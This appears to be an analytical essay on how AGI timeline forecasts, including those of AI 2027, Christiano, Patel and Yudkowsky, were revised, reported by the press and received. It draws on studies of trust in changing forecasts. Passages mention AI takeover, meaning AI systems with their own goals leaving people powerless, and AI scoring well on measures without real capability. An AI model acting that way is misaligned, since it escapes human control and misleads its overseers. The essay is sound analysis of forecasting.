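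Greenblatt has revised his own expectations. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he calculated that at the current trend AI was four years away from doing month-long tasks with 80% reliability. In his post on Anthropic's prediction, he extended METR's trend to a three-hour horizon at 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but AI reached that horizon in April. He had also expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he changed this to "a decent amount faster" and identified "a key place where I was wrong in the past". He could still be right to doubt Anthropic's date, even though he underestimated the pace.

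### Yudkowsky's objection to dates

Yudkowsky dislikes trading dates in general, not just AI 2027's title. He says it is better to answer "I don't know" than to publish a number based on false premises, as he thought Cotra's 2020 report did. But he accepts that someone who calls an estimate mistaken should be willing to say in which direction, and he told Cotra that her dates were too late.

A critic on the forum LessWrong replied that Yudkowsky had implied dates of his own. The critic cited Yudkowsky's bet with the economist Bryan Caplan about the world ending by 2030, his tweet about children not living to see kindergarten, and his habit of attacking late dates much more often than early ones. The critic thought these suggested that Yudkowsky's median for AI that could destroy humanity was 2028 to 2030. They saw a nearly 50% chance that such AI would come after 2037, in which case Cotra's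 stated dates would have been better than Yudkowsky's implied ones.

The bet is weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's beliefs than it looks. In 2017 Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. If the world survives, this amounts to a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone who would otherwise pay at least that rate would gain from the bet at any level of risk, while someone who could borrow at 2% above inflation would gain only if they put the risk above 35%. Yudkowsky also proposed the bet partly as a joke about how reliably Caplan wins his bets.

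His one-sided criticism shows that he expected AI well before 2050, but it doesn't reveal his median. Withholding a median keeps him from claiming knowledge he doesn't have, but it also prevents anyone from scoring his forecast, and he can't fairly take credit for accuracy if AI arrives early.

Eliezer Yudkowsky was more willing to give dates when he was young. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, collected examples in his 2022 essay *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky believed that advanced nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and would wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel argued that people who defer to Yudkowsky because he worried about AI early should also count these failures.

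Yudkowsky had disavowed this work long before Garfinkel wrote. He told visitors to his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. In essays from 2008, he said a central mistake had been to assume that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out for itself what was right. That mistake concerned what AI would want, not when it would arrive. Garfinkel's examples still carry some weight because, like Yudkowsky's later warnings, they involve a powerful technology that appears suddenly and kills everyone by default. How much weight they deserve depends on how far Yudkowsky's reasoning has changed since then.

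### What Paul Christiano said in November 2026

Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he gave three lectures in Toronto, which Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quoted at length, and then an interview that appeared as Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. He described several different risks:

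| Where | Event | Period | Condition | His words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | AI takeover | 3 years | None stated | "high risk" |
| Lecture | AI takeover | 3 years | Development as fast as possible | "something like a coin flip" |
| Lecture | AI takeover | 6–12 months | None stated | "meaningful risk" |
| Interview | AI takeover | 1 year | None stated | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
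| Interview | AI takeover | 1 year | Full speed, without precautions that slow it much | "significantly more than a 10% risk" |
| Interview | Superintelligence | 1 year | No slowdown | "maybe a 1/3 chance" |

By a takeover he means that AI systems with their own goals are in charge, and people are powerless to stop them.

Journalists reported figures from different rows of this table. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, put the three-year period in the headline. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, used the one-year figure. That figure is slightly more precise than what Christiano said, and it covers the 12 months from November, not the calendar year 2027. Wells's subtitle, that AI "will probably kill most of us", goes beyond the lecture. Christiano gave even odds of a takeover only at full speed, and called it "reasonably likely" that many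 people would die in one.

Christiano's figures are consistent. A 50% risk over three years, spread evenly, is about 21% a year. He said that much of the risk lies later in the period, so at full speed he should expect a first-year risk between 10% and 21%.

Christiano presented his position as a response to events. He said the risk had gone from hypothetical, "at some point in the future", to severe within 6–12 months, and he called the previous three to six months "extremely alarming". Constantin reports that he cited hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month, as well as METR's assessment of Anthropic. His view of how things could go wrong has changed less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thought that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing.

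### Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Christiano, had changed his own forecast three days earlier. For about a year and a half he had argued that AI couldn't learn on the job as people do, and that this made it much less useful than its test scores suggested. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get AI to help produce his podcast, and the experience had made his timelines longer.

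Early in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away. On 13 November he wrote that he expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. He announced the new date in his essay's subtitle and said he hadn't believed it a couple of months before.

Patel was persuaded mainly by AI's progress in mathematics, from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI does best, because researchers can quickly test whether a change makes training more efficient and don't need a deep theory of why. So AI that is good only at this kind of work could improve AI in general.

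In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) keeps most of his earlier argument, including that current AI is worse than people at almost everything and can't do his video editing. He used to treat these missing abilities as a reason to expect a long wait. He now expects automated research to supply them, with as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

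One reader, Cindy Wu, objected that choosing a good measure is most of the work, because AI will find ways to score well without becoming more capable. Patel answered that researchers already have measures that are hard to game, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. If Wu is right, progress in mathematics is a poor guide to progress in AI research, and Patel's original date may have been more accurate.

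### Errors in both directions

| Forecaster | Original claim | What happened | Change announced? | Error named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Todd | Forecasts in 2025 for the end of 2026 | Benchmarks and maths moved much faster | Yes, with scores | Yes |
| Cotra | Transformative AI around 2050 | Algorithms improved much faster than she assumed | Yes, in 2022 | In 2022 she mostly cited further thought; in 2026 she named errors in newer forecasts |
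| Anthropic | Powerful AI by early 2027 | Deadline not reached | No change; reaffirmed in September 2025 | Not yet due |
| Yudkowsky | Nanotechnology and superhuman AI by about 2010 | Neither arrived | Yes, he disavowed the work | Yes, but about AI's goals |
| Christiano | A hypothetical risk at some future time | Rapid progress in maths and AI research | Yes | He cited recent events |
| Patel | Superintelligence most of a decade away | The same | Yes | He said his view had changed, but kept much of his argument |

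Yudkowsky's early dates and Amodei's forecast about code were too soon. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025 and found that many of them were too soon as well. Todd, Cotra and Greenblatt mostly erred in the other direction. AI 2027 made both kinds of error. It was too fast overall, but it predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

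When people check their forecasts also affects what they find. Todd and Cotra scored themselves during a run of surprisingly fast progress. Forecasters who reviewed their dates in late 2025 were more likely to conclude that those dates had been too early, as AI 2027 did. Mowshowitz worries that some people are now overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility.

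Ege Erdil, a researcher known for his late dates, still defends one. In 2023, his median scenario was that individual AI labs might earn about $30 billion a year after ten years. Anthropic was earning twice that in less than three years. Yet in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 27 November 2026), his median for full automation was 2040. He gave about a 20% chance that AI would outdo every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's late date is consistent with the fast revenue growth because AI companies can earn a great deal long before AI can do every job. He also made predictions that people can check much sooner. By next year, he expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

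## How did the press, officials, critics and followers take the revisions?

In January 2026, several newspapers reported that AI 2027's lead author, Kokotajlo, had pushed back his forecast of AI catastrophe. The Guardian wrote that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", in an article that the Irish Examiner also ran, as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. According to the article, he and his co-authors had expected AI to code autonomously in 2027 but now expected this in the early 2030s, with superintelligence in 2034. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* gave the same date for superintelligence and described "about a three-year delay".

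Sheridan (2026), in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*, an article for the business magazine Inc., wrongly reported that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027, and said the authors were now "going back on their predictions". In the authors' story, AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030, and only in one of the two endings.

Smaller outlets reported the revision. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) treated it as a reprieve. TechCentral.ie repeated the 2034 date but wrongly placed the story's extinction in "the mid-2030s" instead of mid-2030.

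### How two and a half years became seven

The AI Futures Project published a list of the errors later that month. The AI Futures Project named five outlets:

| Error | Outlets the authors named |
|---|---|
| Implied that the authors had been confident of a 2027 date | Guardian, Inc., Daily Mirror |
| Compared the old modal year with the new model's output | Guardian, Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror |
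| Compared the old modal year with Kokotajlo's new medians | Washington Post |
| Presented dates based on Lifland's inputs as Kokotajlo's view | Guardian, Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror |

Anyone who compared 2027 with 2034 would think that Kokotajlo had added seven years to his forecast. His median for AGI had actually moved by about two and a half. The AI Futures Project treats a bare year as its midpoint, and on that convention the seven years break down as follows:

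| Step | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch from Kokotajlo's most likely year at launch to his median at launch | 2027 | 2028 | 1.0 |
| Kokotajlo changes his median | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 |
| Switch from his AGI median to the new model's date for superintelligence, with Lifland's inputs | December 2030 | 2034 | 3.5 |

Only the middle step is a change of mind, so the comparison made Kokotajlo's revision look nearly three times as large as it was, and Lifland's twice as large. Lifland's AGI median had moved three and a half years, from 2031 to January 2035.

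The reports about automated coding had the same problem. Going from 2027 to the "early 2030s" suggests a delay of at least three years, but Lifland's median for the coding milestone had moved less than two years, from 2030 to early 2032. The new milestone was slightly easier, so that shift understates the delay.

The Independent's "three-year delay" was about right for both men, but 2027 plus three is 2030, and the same sentence gave 2034.

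The team's complaint about implied confidence is more justified against Inc. than against the Guardian. The Guardian's reporter mentioned that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines, and quoted Kokotajlo saying that the team's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published". A careful reader could have worked out that the comparison with 2027 was misleading. But "some" was too weak, because Kokotajlo's own median had already been 2028, and the article's opening sentences gave a simpler account.

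The AI Futures Project wrote to each publication's contact address. It reported in the comments under its post that only one had replied, denying any error. A commenter suggested writing to the reporters and their editors instead. The Independent's article carries no correction, and neither does the Irish Examiner's copy of the Guardian article, though a syndicated copy might not include changes made to the original.

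One reader who followed the authors' work told them that their reasons for changing their minds would be more interesting than the new dates, and Lifland replied "Fair enough". Another asked whether the risk of catastrophe had changed. One of the authors answered that bad news about governance and good news about technical safety had roughly cancelled out over the past few years. The later date, which newspapers had reported as a delay to doom, had not made this author noticeably less worried about the outcome.

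### The White House and GPT-5

Two American officials had already declared short timelines wrong in 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and it disappointed many people who had expected a big step towards AGI. David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI czar, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction and "now effectively proven wrong".

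Both remarks appear in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces a set of interviews from MIT Technology Review's December 2025 issue on AI hype. Kokotajlo called the posts by the two officials, Sacks and Krishnan, "deranged and/or dishonest" and thought AI policy was getting worse. Neither official responded to requests for comment.

A disappointing model in August 2025 could not prove a forecast of AGI in 2027 or 2028 wrong. The forecaster in the earlier lognormal example, whose median was autumn 2028, would have given AGI less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of arriving by August 2025. Almost everyone, including the people Krishnan was criticising, had predicted that it would not arrive by then.

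GPT-5 was some evidence about the pace of progress. Kokotajlo moved his median to the end of 2029 that same month, and he and Lifland later judged that progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. An official who said that AI was advancing more slowly than in AI 2027 would have been right. But neither of the quoted remarks mentions AI 2027 or anyone's revised dates, so the officials seem to have been reacting to the same evidence as the forecasters, not to the forecasters' revisions.

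### Safety advocates on their own longer dates

MIT Technology Review interviewed 20 people who study or campaign for AI safety. Most said their timelines to dangerous systems had lengthened slightly over the past year. "Thank God we have more time," researcher Jeffrey Ladish said. They were also frustrated because they feared politicians would take the apparent slowdown as a reason to weaken rules such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53.

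Some of them denied that near dates had ever been essential to their argument. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that it "isn't about imminence". The danger doesn't depend on the date, since a system that people can't control would be as harmful in 2045 as in 2027, but some of the policies that safety advocates propose do. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that it was "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow frontier development *if* a SAR was coming in 2027. If the date slips by ten years, much of the case for pausing immediately disappears.

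Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, gave a reason for concern that depends less on small revisions. She said experts used to expect AGI in many decades, and most now expect it in anywhere from a few years to 20 years. She thought even a 30-year wait would justify having many people work on the problem. Lifland's forecasts are an extreme case of the shift she described. His median was 39 years away in 2021 and nine years away in January 2026, after the delay that made the news.

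### Did early dates feed the race?

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, dismissed AI 2027 as a "work of fiction". In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he later accused people who predict imminent AGI of helping to cause what they fear. He argued that their warnings are free publicity for AI companies, and more convincing than advertising because the people giving them seem independent. In his view, this publicity makes the companies richer and persuades governments that national survival depends on the technology, so governments rush to use it before it is reliable.

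Marcus's main example was the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted the use of its AI for mass surveillance and for autonomous drones with no human in the loop. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, then turned to OpenAI, which signed a contract that Marcus considered weak and full of loopholes. Marcus thinks Hegseth was so aggressive partly because of the hype. He drew on an essay by Casey Mock, who wrote that the doomers had imagined AI systems disobeying their makers but had not considered what the current American government would do with a technology it had heard described as the hinge of history.

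*SE Gyges response to AI 2027* argues that the techno-thriller material about racing China in AI 2027 drowns out the case for safety, possibly because one of its authors rewrote the text to be more entertaining.

According to the Irish Examiner, US vice-president JD Vance seemed to refer to AI 2027 in an interview about the arms race with China. Sheridan reports that Vance later urged Pope Leo XIV to provide international leadership to help the world avoid outcomes like those in the scenario. Vance could have taken the race seriously without AI 2027, so neither report shows that the scenario changed what he did.

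Marcus's causal claim has a similar gap, because he doesn't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the products. Companies already pay tens of billions of dollars a year for AI because they find it useful. A defence department would probably want a technology like that even if nobody had forecast AGI.

His argument also depends on the early dates being badly wrong, which he assumed. He supported this with a list of AI weaknesses he had compiled in the summer of 2025. He noted that language models broke the rules of chess, miscounted letters and made things up, and he saw no evidence that they could compete with human scientists beyond menial work such as completing code. By November 2026, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Other items on his list, such as the lack of autonomous humanoid robots, have held up better. If AGI does arrive in 2027 or 2028, the people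 who warned of it early will have advertised something real, and governments will have had good reason to pay attention.

Still, an accurate forecast can speed up a race just as a false one can. Lifland and colleagues warned in November that if companies train a SAR soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and perhaps the model itself. They meant this as a reason to pause, but a government could just as easily treat it as a reason to spend more on security and train one first.

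### The "crying wolf" charge

Marcus also worried about a "boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive". Before AI 2027 came out, the journalist Kevin Roose had said that people were starting to discount the warnings because companies kept releasing new systems without the world ending.

The usual reply to critics is that a warning can't be called a false alarm until its date has passed, which isn't true of most of the well-known warnings. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, expected AI to become smarter than people within five to 20 years, so nobody can say he was wrong until 2043. Critics also tend to count policy proposals as predictions. Someone who wants the government to inspect every model above a certain size may think a disaster is unlikely but worth guarding against.

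This reply is sound for AI 2027, whose dates are still in the future, but it doesn't apply to everyone. Yudkowsky's youthful forecast about nanotechnology failed, though he disowned it. Some safety groups have also proposed strict controls for models no more powerful than ones already on the market. Those models turned out to be fairly harmless, and people understandably remember a false alarm, even though the groups had made no prediction. A 20-year window also protects the forecaster from the charge for so long that the public has little way to judge the warning.

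If a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by a certain date and the audience hears only the date, the forecaster will seem to have raised a false alarm 60% of the time. The press errors of January 2026 made this more likely. When May 2027 comes and the world hasn't ended, readers who believed the Inc. article may blame Kokotajlo for a prediction he never made.

### Too late, or too far?

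After the authors returned their forecast to 2027 in November 2026, Mowshowitz asked people who were only then changing their own forecasts what they had expected METR to find inside Anthropic.

The no-drift rule makes his complaint that these updates were overdue more precise. Suppose a forecaster would give a SAR in 2027 a 50% chance if METR confirmed the AI companies' claims about their faster pace, and 15% if it didn't. If they thought METR was 80% likely to confirm the claims, they should already have been at 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 15% = 43%, and the confirmation should have moved them only seven points. Someone who jumped from 20% to 50% must have given confirmation a one-in-seven chance, which makes sense only if they thought the companies were exaggerating.

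Mowshowitz, who also worried about overreaction, said he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) existed by the end of 2028, even without a deliberate slowdown. He therefore rejected both plans that would take too long if the decisive events came in 2027 and plans that would fail if they came later.

### Tadepalli's case against 2027

Tadepalli thought people were updating too quickly. His first argument was that METR had found AI speeding up AI research at one company, which is evidence about when a SAR will arrive but much weaker evidence about the step from a SAR to TED-AI. People with long timelines mostly doubt that step, because AI may need data from other fields that better research methods can't supply. If they were right to doubt it in October, METR's report gave them little reason to stop. Davidson was more willing to draw a conclusion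 about what happens after automation, and made a "moderate update" towards an intelligence explosion.

Tadepalli then quantified his suggestion that more computing power for experiments had helped Anthropic. A company has good reason to give its researchers more computing power when they become more productive. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the growth rate of computing power for experiments would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI. Calculations that assume this computing power stayed on its old trend would attribute that part of the speed-up to AI too.

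Tadepalli also doubted the 12x speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported, and he worked out what the 7x figure from his own earlier analysis would imply. His figures fit a rule that making every researcher *s* times faster is worth as much as having *s*² times as many researchers. At 7x, AI would be worth a 49-fold increase in staff, so Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to losing access to frontier AI. He suspected that the researchers would disagree if anyone put it to them this way.

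OpenAI had asked its researchers a question of this kind. The median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. If the remaining 60% could do the same work, using frontier AI is equivalent to having 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 times as many people. The square root of that is a speed-up of about 1.3x, which in Greenblatt's model makes overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

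The two surveys measure slightly different things. OpenAI's researchers compared the latest AI with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so their answers leave out whatever help GPT-5.2 gave them. Tadepalli accepted that the true figure was probably higher than 1.3x. But even if it were well above that, AI's effect on overall progress would still be far below the 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues inferred. The question's wording may also affect researchers' answers. Tadepalli guessed that people who say AI makes them "12x" as productive would hesitate to call themselves 1,100% more productive.

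He also cited Google DeepMind's recovery as evidence. Its public models had been far behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's six months earlier, but by November they were competitive again. If AI's help with research now determined which company led, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. He acknowledged that DeepMind might still trail on models it hadn't released.

Tadepalli called people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". Some had posted that METR's findings made them feel physically ill, while OpenAI's survey and DeepMind's recovery both pointed towards later dates. The revisions by AI 2027's authors don't show a simple bias of this kind. Lifland reacted strongly in both directions. He added four years to his AGI median between April and November 2025, when the evidence seemed to favour later dates, and a year later took at least two years off his coding median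 in 12 weeks.

### Other evidence for later dates

METR itself published some evidence for caution ten days after the authors' update. It had added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. METR found that AI was still improving exponentially on some kinds of work but was weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

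Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so this result is evidence against a SAR in 2027 as well as against the later step to TED-AI. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

Naam (2026) compared the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80% reliability, the task lengths in the original AI 2027 scenario were 111 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 114 times as long as those in Google's. Estimates based on METR's measurements were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A factor of 111 is nearly seven doublings, or about 27 months at four months per doubling. If the gap stayed constant, it would delay the scenario's superhuman coder from March 2027 to mid-2029. Naam found that the gap was growing, which would delay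 it further.

Naam's data came from OpenAI and Google, while METR studied Anthropic. Tadepalli thought DeepMind's results on research automation looked closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic. Anthropic may therefore be ahead, or METR may have overestimated Anthropic's acceleration. Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to tell which.

### What sceptics should concede

The philosopher Dan Williams is sympathetic to the sceptics but thinks they should give the other side more credit. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) wrote that none of the arguments against imminent superintelligence is decisive. He concluded that sceptics should accept that it might happen, and that governments should take the possibility seriously when making decisions.

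He also argued that the best sceptical arguments dispute the speed and scale of change, not its direction. They suggest that AI will take longer to improve itself, that its abilities will be more uneven and that society will change more gradually.

Williams thinks the people he affectionately calls crazy have the better forecasting record, at least on what AI can do. In a 2022 tournament, a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025, so their forecast has a Brier score of 0.95, almost the worst possible. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years up to 2026 has held up well by comparison.

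Correctly predicting the direction of AI progress is easier than predicting its timing, however, and supports fewer policies. Everyone from Kokotajlo to Erdil expects AI to become much more capable, but whether companies should stop training frontier models now, as Lifland and colleagues want, depends on whether the next big step is one year away or ten. Williams still starts from the view that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and it is an extraordinary claim that the fastest transformation in human history will begin within a few years.

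### Which revision made the news

The move to later dates seems to have received much more newspaper coverage than the return to 2027. At least seven outlets reported the later dates in January 2026: the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post, the Daily Mirror, Inc., eWeek and TechCentral.ie. The Irish Examiner and probably others reprinted the Guardian's article.

The documented replies to the November forecast come mainly from newsletters by writers who already followed the subject. MIT Technology Review reported on METR's new measurements and mentioned its study of Anthropic, and other journalists covered Christiano's warning of an AI takeover. None of these stories included the news that Kokotajlo had abandoned the dates readers had seen in January.

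This count is not systematic. The AI Futures Project named most of the January articles because it was complaining about them, and it had no similar reason to list coverage in November. The November revision was also less than a month old in early December. But the January story was easier to put in a headline, because it was about a doomsayer delaying doomsday, while the November forecast was a probability range for a milestone that few newspaper readers had heard of.

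The AI Futures Project put a note at the top of its January clarification pointing readers to its newer forecast from April. The Independent's article has no such note, so people who find it will still read that superintelligence is due in 2034.

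## Does changing a forecast or admitting an error cost trust?

No published experiment seems to have tested how people react when a forecaster changes a date for AGI. The closest evidence comes from psychologists who showed volunteers forecasts of snow, climate or Covid-19 that changed, and from studies of scientists who admitted that a finding was wrong. In the snow experiments, changing a forecast reduced trust somewhat, and being wrong reduced it more. Scientists who admitted a mistake after others had exposed it were rated better than those who defended it.

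These results may not transfer well to AI. People can check a weather forecast within days, but they can check an AGI date only once, and even then they may disagree about whether AGI has arrived. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that experts "necessarily lack track records on AGI prediction specifically". Readers therefore have to judge these experts mainly by their reasoning, confidence and revisions. A revision might matter more to them than to someone who can look back on years of weather forecasts.

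### Snow forecasts that change overnight

Meteorologists sometimes hesitate to change a forecast because they fear losing the public's trust. In October 2016, forecasters in Washington State warned that historic winds would arrive on a Saturday. By late Friday the danger was clearly receding, but they didn't immediately tone down the public forecast. The extreme winds never came, and critics across the country accused them of gross exaggeration.

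In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn measured how changing a forecast affects trust. Psychology students used snow forecasts from Monday and Tuesday to advise schools on whether to close on Wednesday. They lost 2 points for closing a school and 6 for keeping it open through six or more inches of snow. They then learned how much snow had fallen and rated their trust in that week's forecasts on a six-point scale. Tuesday's forecast differed from Monday's in half of the main trials, and it also turned out wrong in half of them.

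The table shows average trust ratings and effect sizes, measured as Cohen's d. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Experiment | Students | Trust: unchanged / changed | Effect of changing (d) | Trust: right / wrong | Effect of being wrong (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 363 | 3.21 / 3.07 | 0.24 | 3.35 / 2.93 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 162 | 3.32 / 3.12 | 0.34 | 3.42 / 3.03 | 0.69 |
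| 3 | 158 | 3.40 / 3.05 | 0.61 | 3.45 / 3.00 | 0.79 |

The third experiment gives the fairest comparison between changing a forecast and being wrong, because every change and every error was two inches and crossed the six-inch threshold at which students should close the school. Changing the forecast lowered trust by about a third of a point, and being wrong lowered it by slightly under half a point. Monday's forecast was right in half of the trials where Tuesday's was wrong, which may have narrowed the gap.

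A forecaster who gets new information must either change the forecast or keep it to stay consistent. In the first two experiments, students trusted a changed forecast that proved right more than an unchanged one that proved wrong (3.25 to 2.96 and 3.29 to 3.10). In the third, the difference (3.21 to 3.11) could have been due to chance. Forecasts that changed and then proved wrong got the lowest ratings, from 2.89 to 2.96.

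Kokotajlo could end up in that last group whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030. If it arrives in 2027, people can say he moved away from roughly the right date in 2025. If it arrives in 2030, they can say he had the right date in January 2026 and abandoned it. Burgeno and Joslyn didn't test forecasters who change their minds and then change back.

The ratings in the table all came after the snow fell. People reading AGI forecasts don't know the outcome yet, so the ratings students gave before the snowfall are closer to their situation. Changing the forecast had a smaller effect on those earlier ratings (d = 0.17, 0.24 and 0.39 in the three experiments).

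Students mostly relied on the newer forecast. An extra inch in Tuesday's forecast raised their estimate by about 0.8 inches, while an extra inch in Monday's raised it by only 0.04 to 0.13. This was reasonable because Tuesday's forecasts were right half the time and Monday's a quarter of the time. Most people also know that weather forecasts improve as the day approaches. AGI forecasters can't yet show that their newer dates are more accurate than their older ones, so readers have less reason to let a new date replace an old one.

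A changed forecast also made students more careful. In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was four inches, they closed 23% of schools if Monday's forecast had been different and 9% if it had been the same. Someone who sees AGI forecasts keep changing might likewise prepare for a wider range of dates instead of dismissing the forecasts.

Changing advice may do more harm than changing numbers. Burgeno and Joslyn cite a study of Hurricane Katrina suggesting that conflicting evacuation orders led some African American residents to take the danger less seriously and stay. AI forecasters often attach advice to their dates, as Lifland and colleagues did when they called for a pause. They may lose more trust by withdrawing that advice than by changing only the date.

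The loss of trust generally didn't build up when the same forecaster kept changing forecasts, which suggests that students blamed the individual forecast more than the forecaster. But each week's forecast was for a new snowfall in a different school district, and the revisions were in inches of snow. The AI 2027 forecasters have repeatedly changed the date of a single event by years. Burgeno and Joslyn call for tests outside weather and over other time horizons.

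### One revision looks like a trend

People who see a forecast change once tend to expect another change in the same direction. Hohle and Teigen (2015), in *Forecasting forecasts*, gave 62 students in Oslo two reports by a fictional climate scientist. Her latest report always put the chance of about 3°C of warming by 2100 at 70%. On average, students who thought her earlier figure had been 60% expected her next figure to be 75%, while those who thought it had been 80% expected 62%.

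The pattern held across five studies with 694 people in total, covering sea levels, harvests, landslides and earthquakes as well as temperature. Only 2–22% of people in any group expected the next forecast to match the latest one. In the second study, 243 Americans read about either a scientist or a computer model. The trend was expected to continue by 73% of those who read about the scientist and 68% of those who read about the model, so suspicion that human experts change their minds too slowly can't fully explain the effect.

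It is usually a mistake to expect a trend in someone's probability estimates to continue. Under the no-drift rule, a scientist who expects her estimate to rise, on average, should raise it now. Median dates for AGI are a partial exception, because they move later as time passes without AGI. Even so, one later date is a poor reason to expect another large delay. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to the end of 2029 and then to 2030, so a reader might have expected 2031 next, but in April 2026 he moved it about a year and a half earlier. The authors' latest forecast, from November 2026, brought AGI closer again, and readers may now make the opposite mistake of assuming that the next date will be earlier still.

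In *When probabilities change*, Hohle and Teigen (2018) looked for ways to remove the effect. It persisted when people thought about the reasons for the revision, and even when the two forecasts came from different experts. It disappeared when people saw an earlier forecast that broke the trend, for example when the forecasts went from 70% to 60% and back to 70%. The AI 2027 team pushed its dates back in 2025 and brought them forward in 2026, so readers who see the whole history should be less likely to expect a trend than those who see only the last two dates.

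Hohle and Teigen also found that people see two forecasters as agreeing more when both revise in the same direction, even if their numbers differ. In April and August 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their AC medians earlier, but in August the medians were still more than two years apart. Readers who notice only the direction could miss that gap.

A lowered forecast can also look worse in hindsight. When an event happened, people judged a forecast that had dropped from 50% to 40% as less accurate than one that had been 40% from the start, although a scoring rule applied to the final forecasts would rate them equally. If AGI arrives in 2027, a forecaster who lowered their estimate of its probability during 2025 may get more blame than a sceptic who gave the same low figure all along.

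### Rising and falling risks

The direction of a revision can also change how close an event feels. In *How Changing Predictions Affect Our Decision-Making*, Nathan Collins describes an experiment in which the psychologists Sam Maglio and Evan Polman told 76 people on a university campus that scientists now saw a 30% chance of climate change making barn swallows extinct by 2050. They told each person that the earlier estimate had been 20%, 30% or 40%. People who heard that the estimate had risen felt the extinction was 36% closer than those who heard that it had fallen, and 11% closer than those who heard that it had not changed.

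Maglio and Polman ran ten studies on subjects from weather to wine. Their explanation, reported in the University of Toronto's *What's the likelihood of THAT happening?*, is that people take a revision as a sign of a trend. Some of the studies measured decisions as well as feelings. At a farmers' market, slightly raising the estimated chance that an expensive wine was defective led shoppers to choose a much cheaper one.

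Hohle and Teigen's landslide study had a similar result. They asked 78 students which of three mountains, all currently at moderate risk of a landslide, would most worry the people living below it. Most (61%) chose the mountain where the risk had risen from low, and 28% chose the one where it had fallen from high. The level of risk mattered more when people could compare different levels directly. In the earthquake study, people who saw three cities side by side expected less worry in a city whose risk had risen to 35% than in one whose risk had fallen to 45%. Among people who saw only one city, expected worry was about the same for both.

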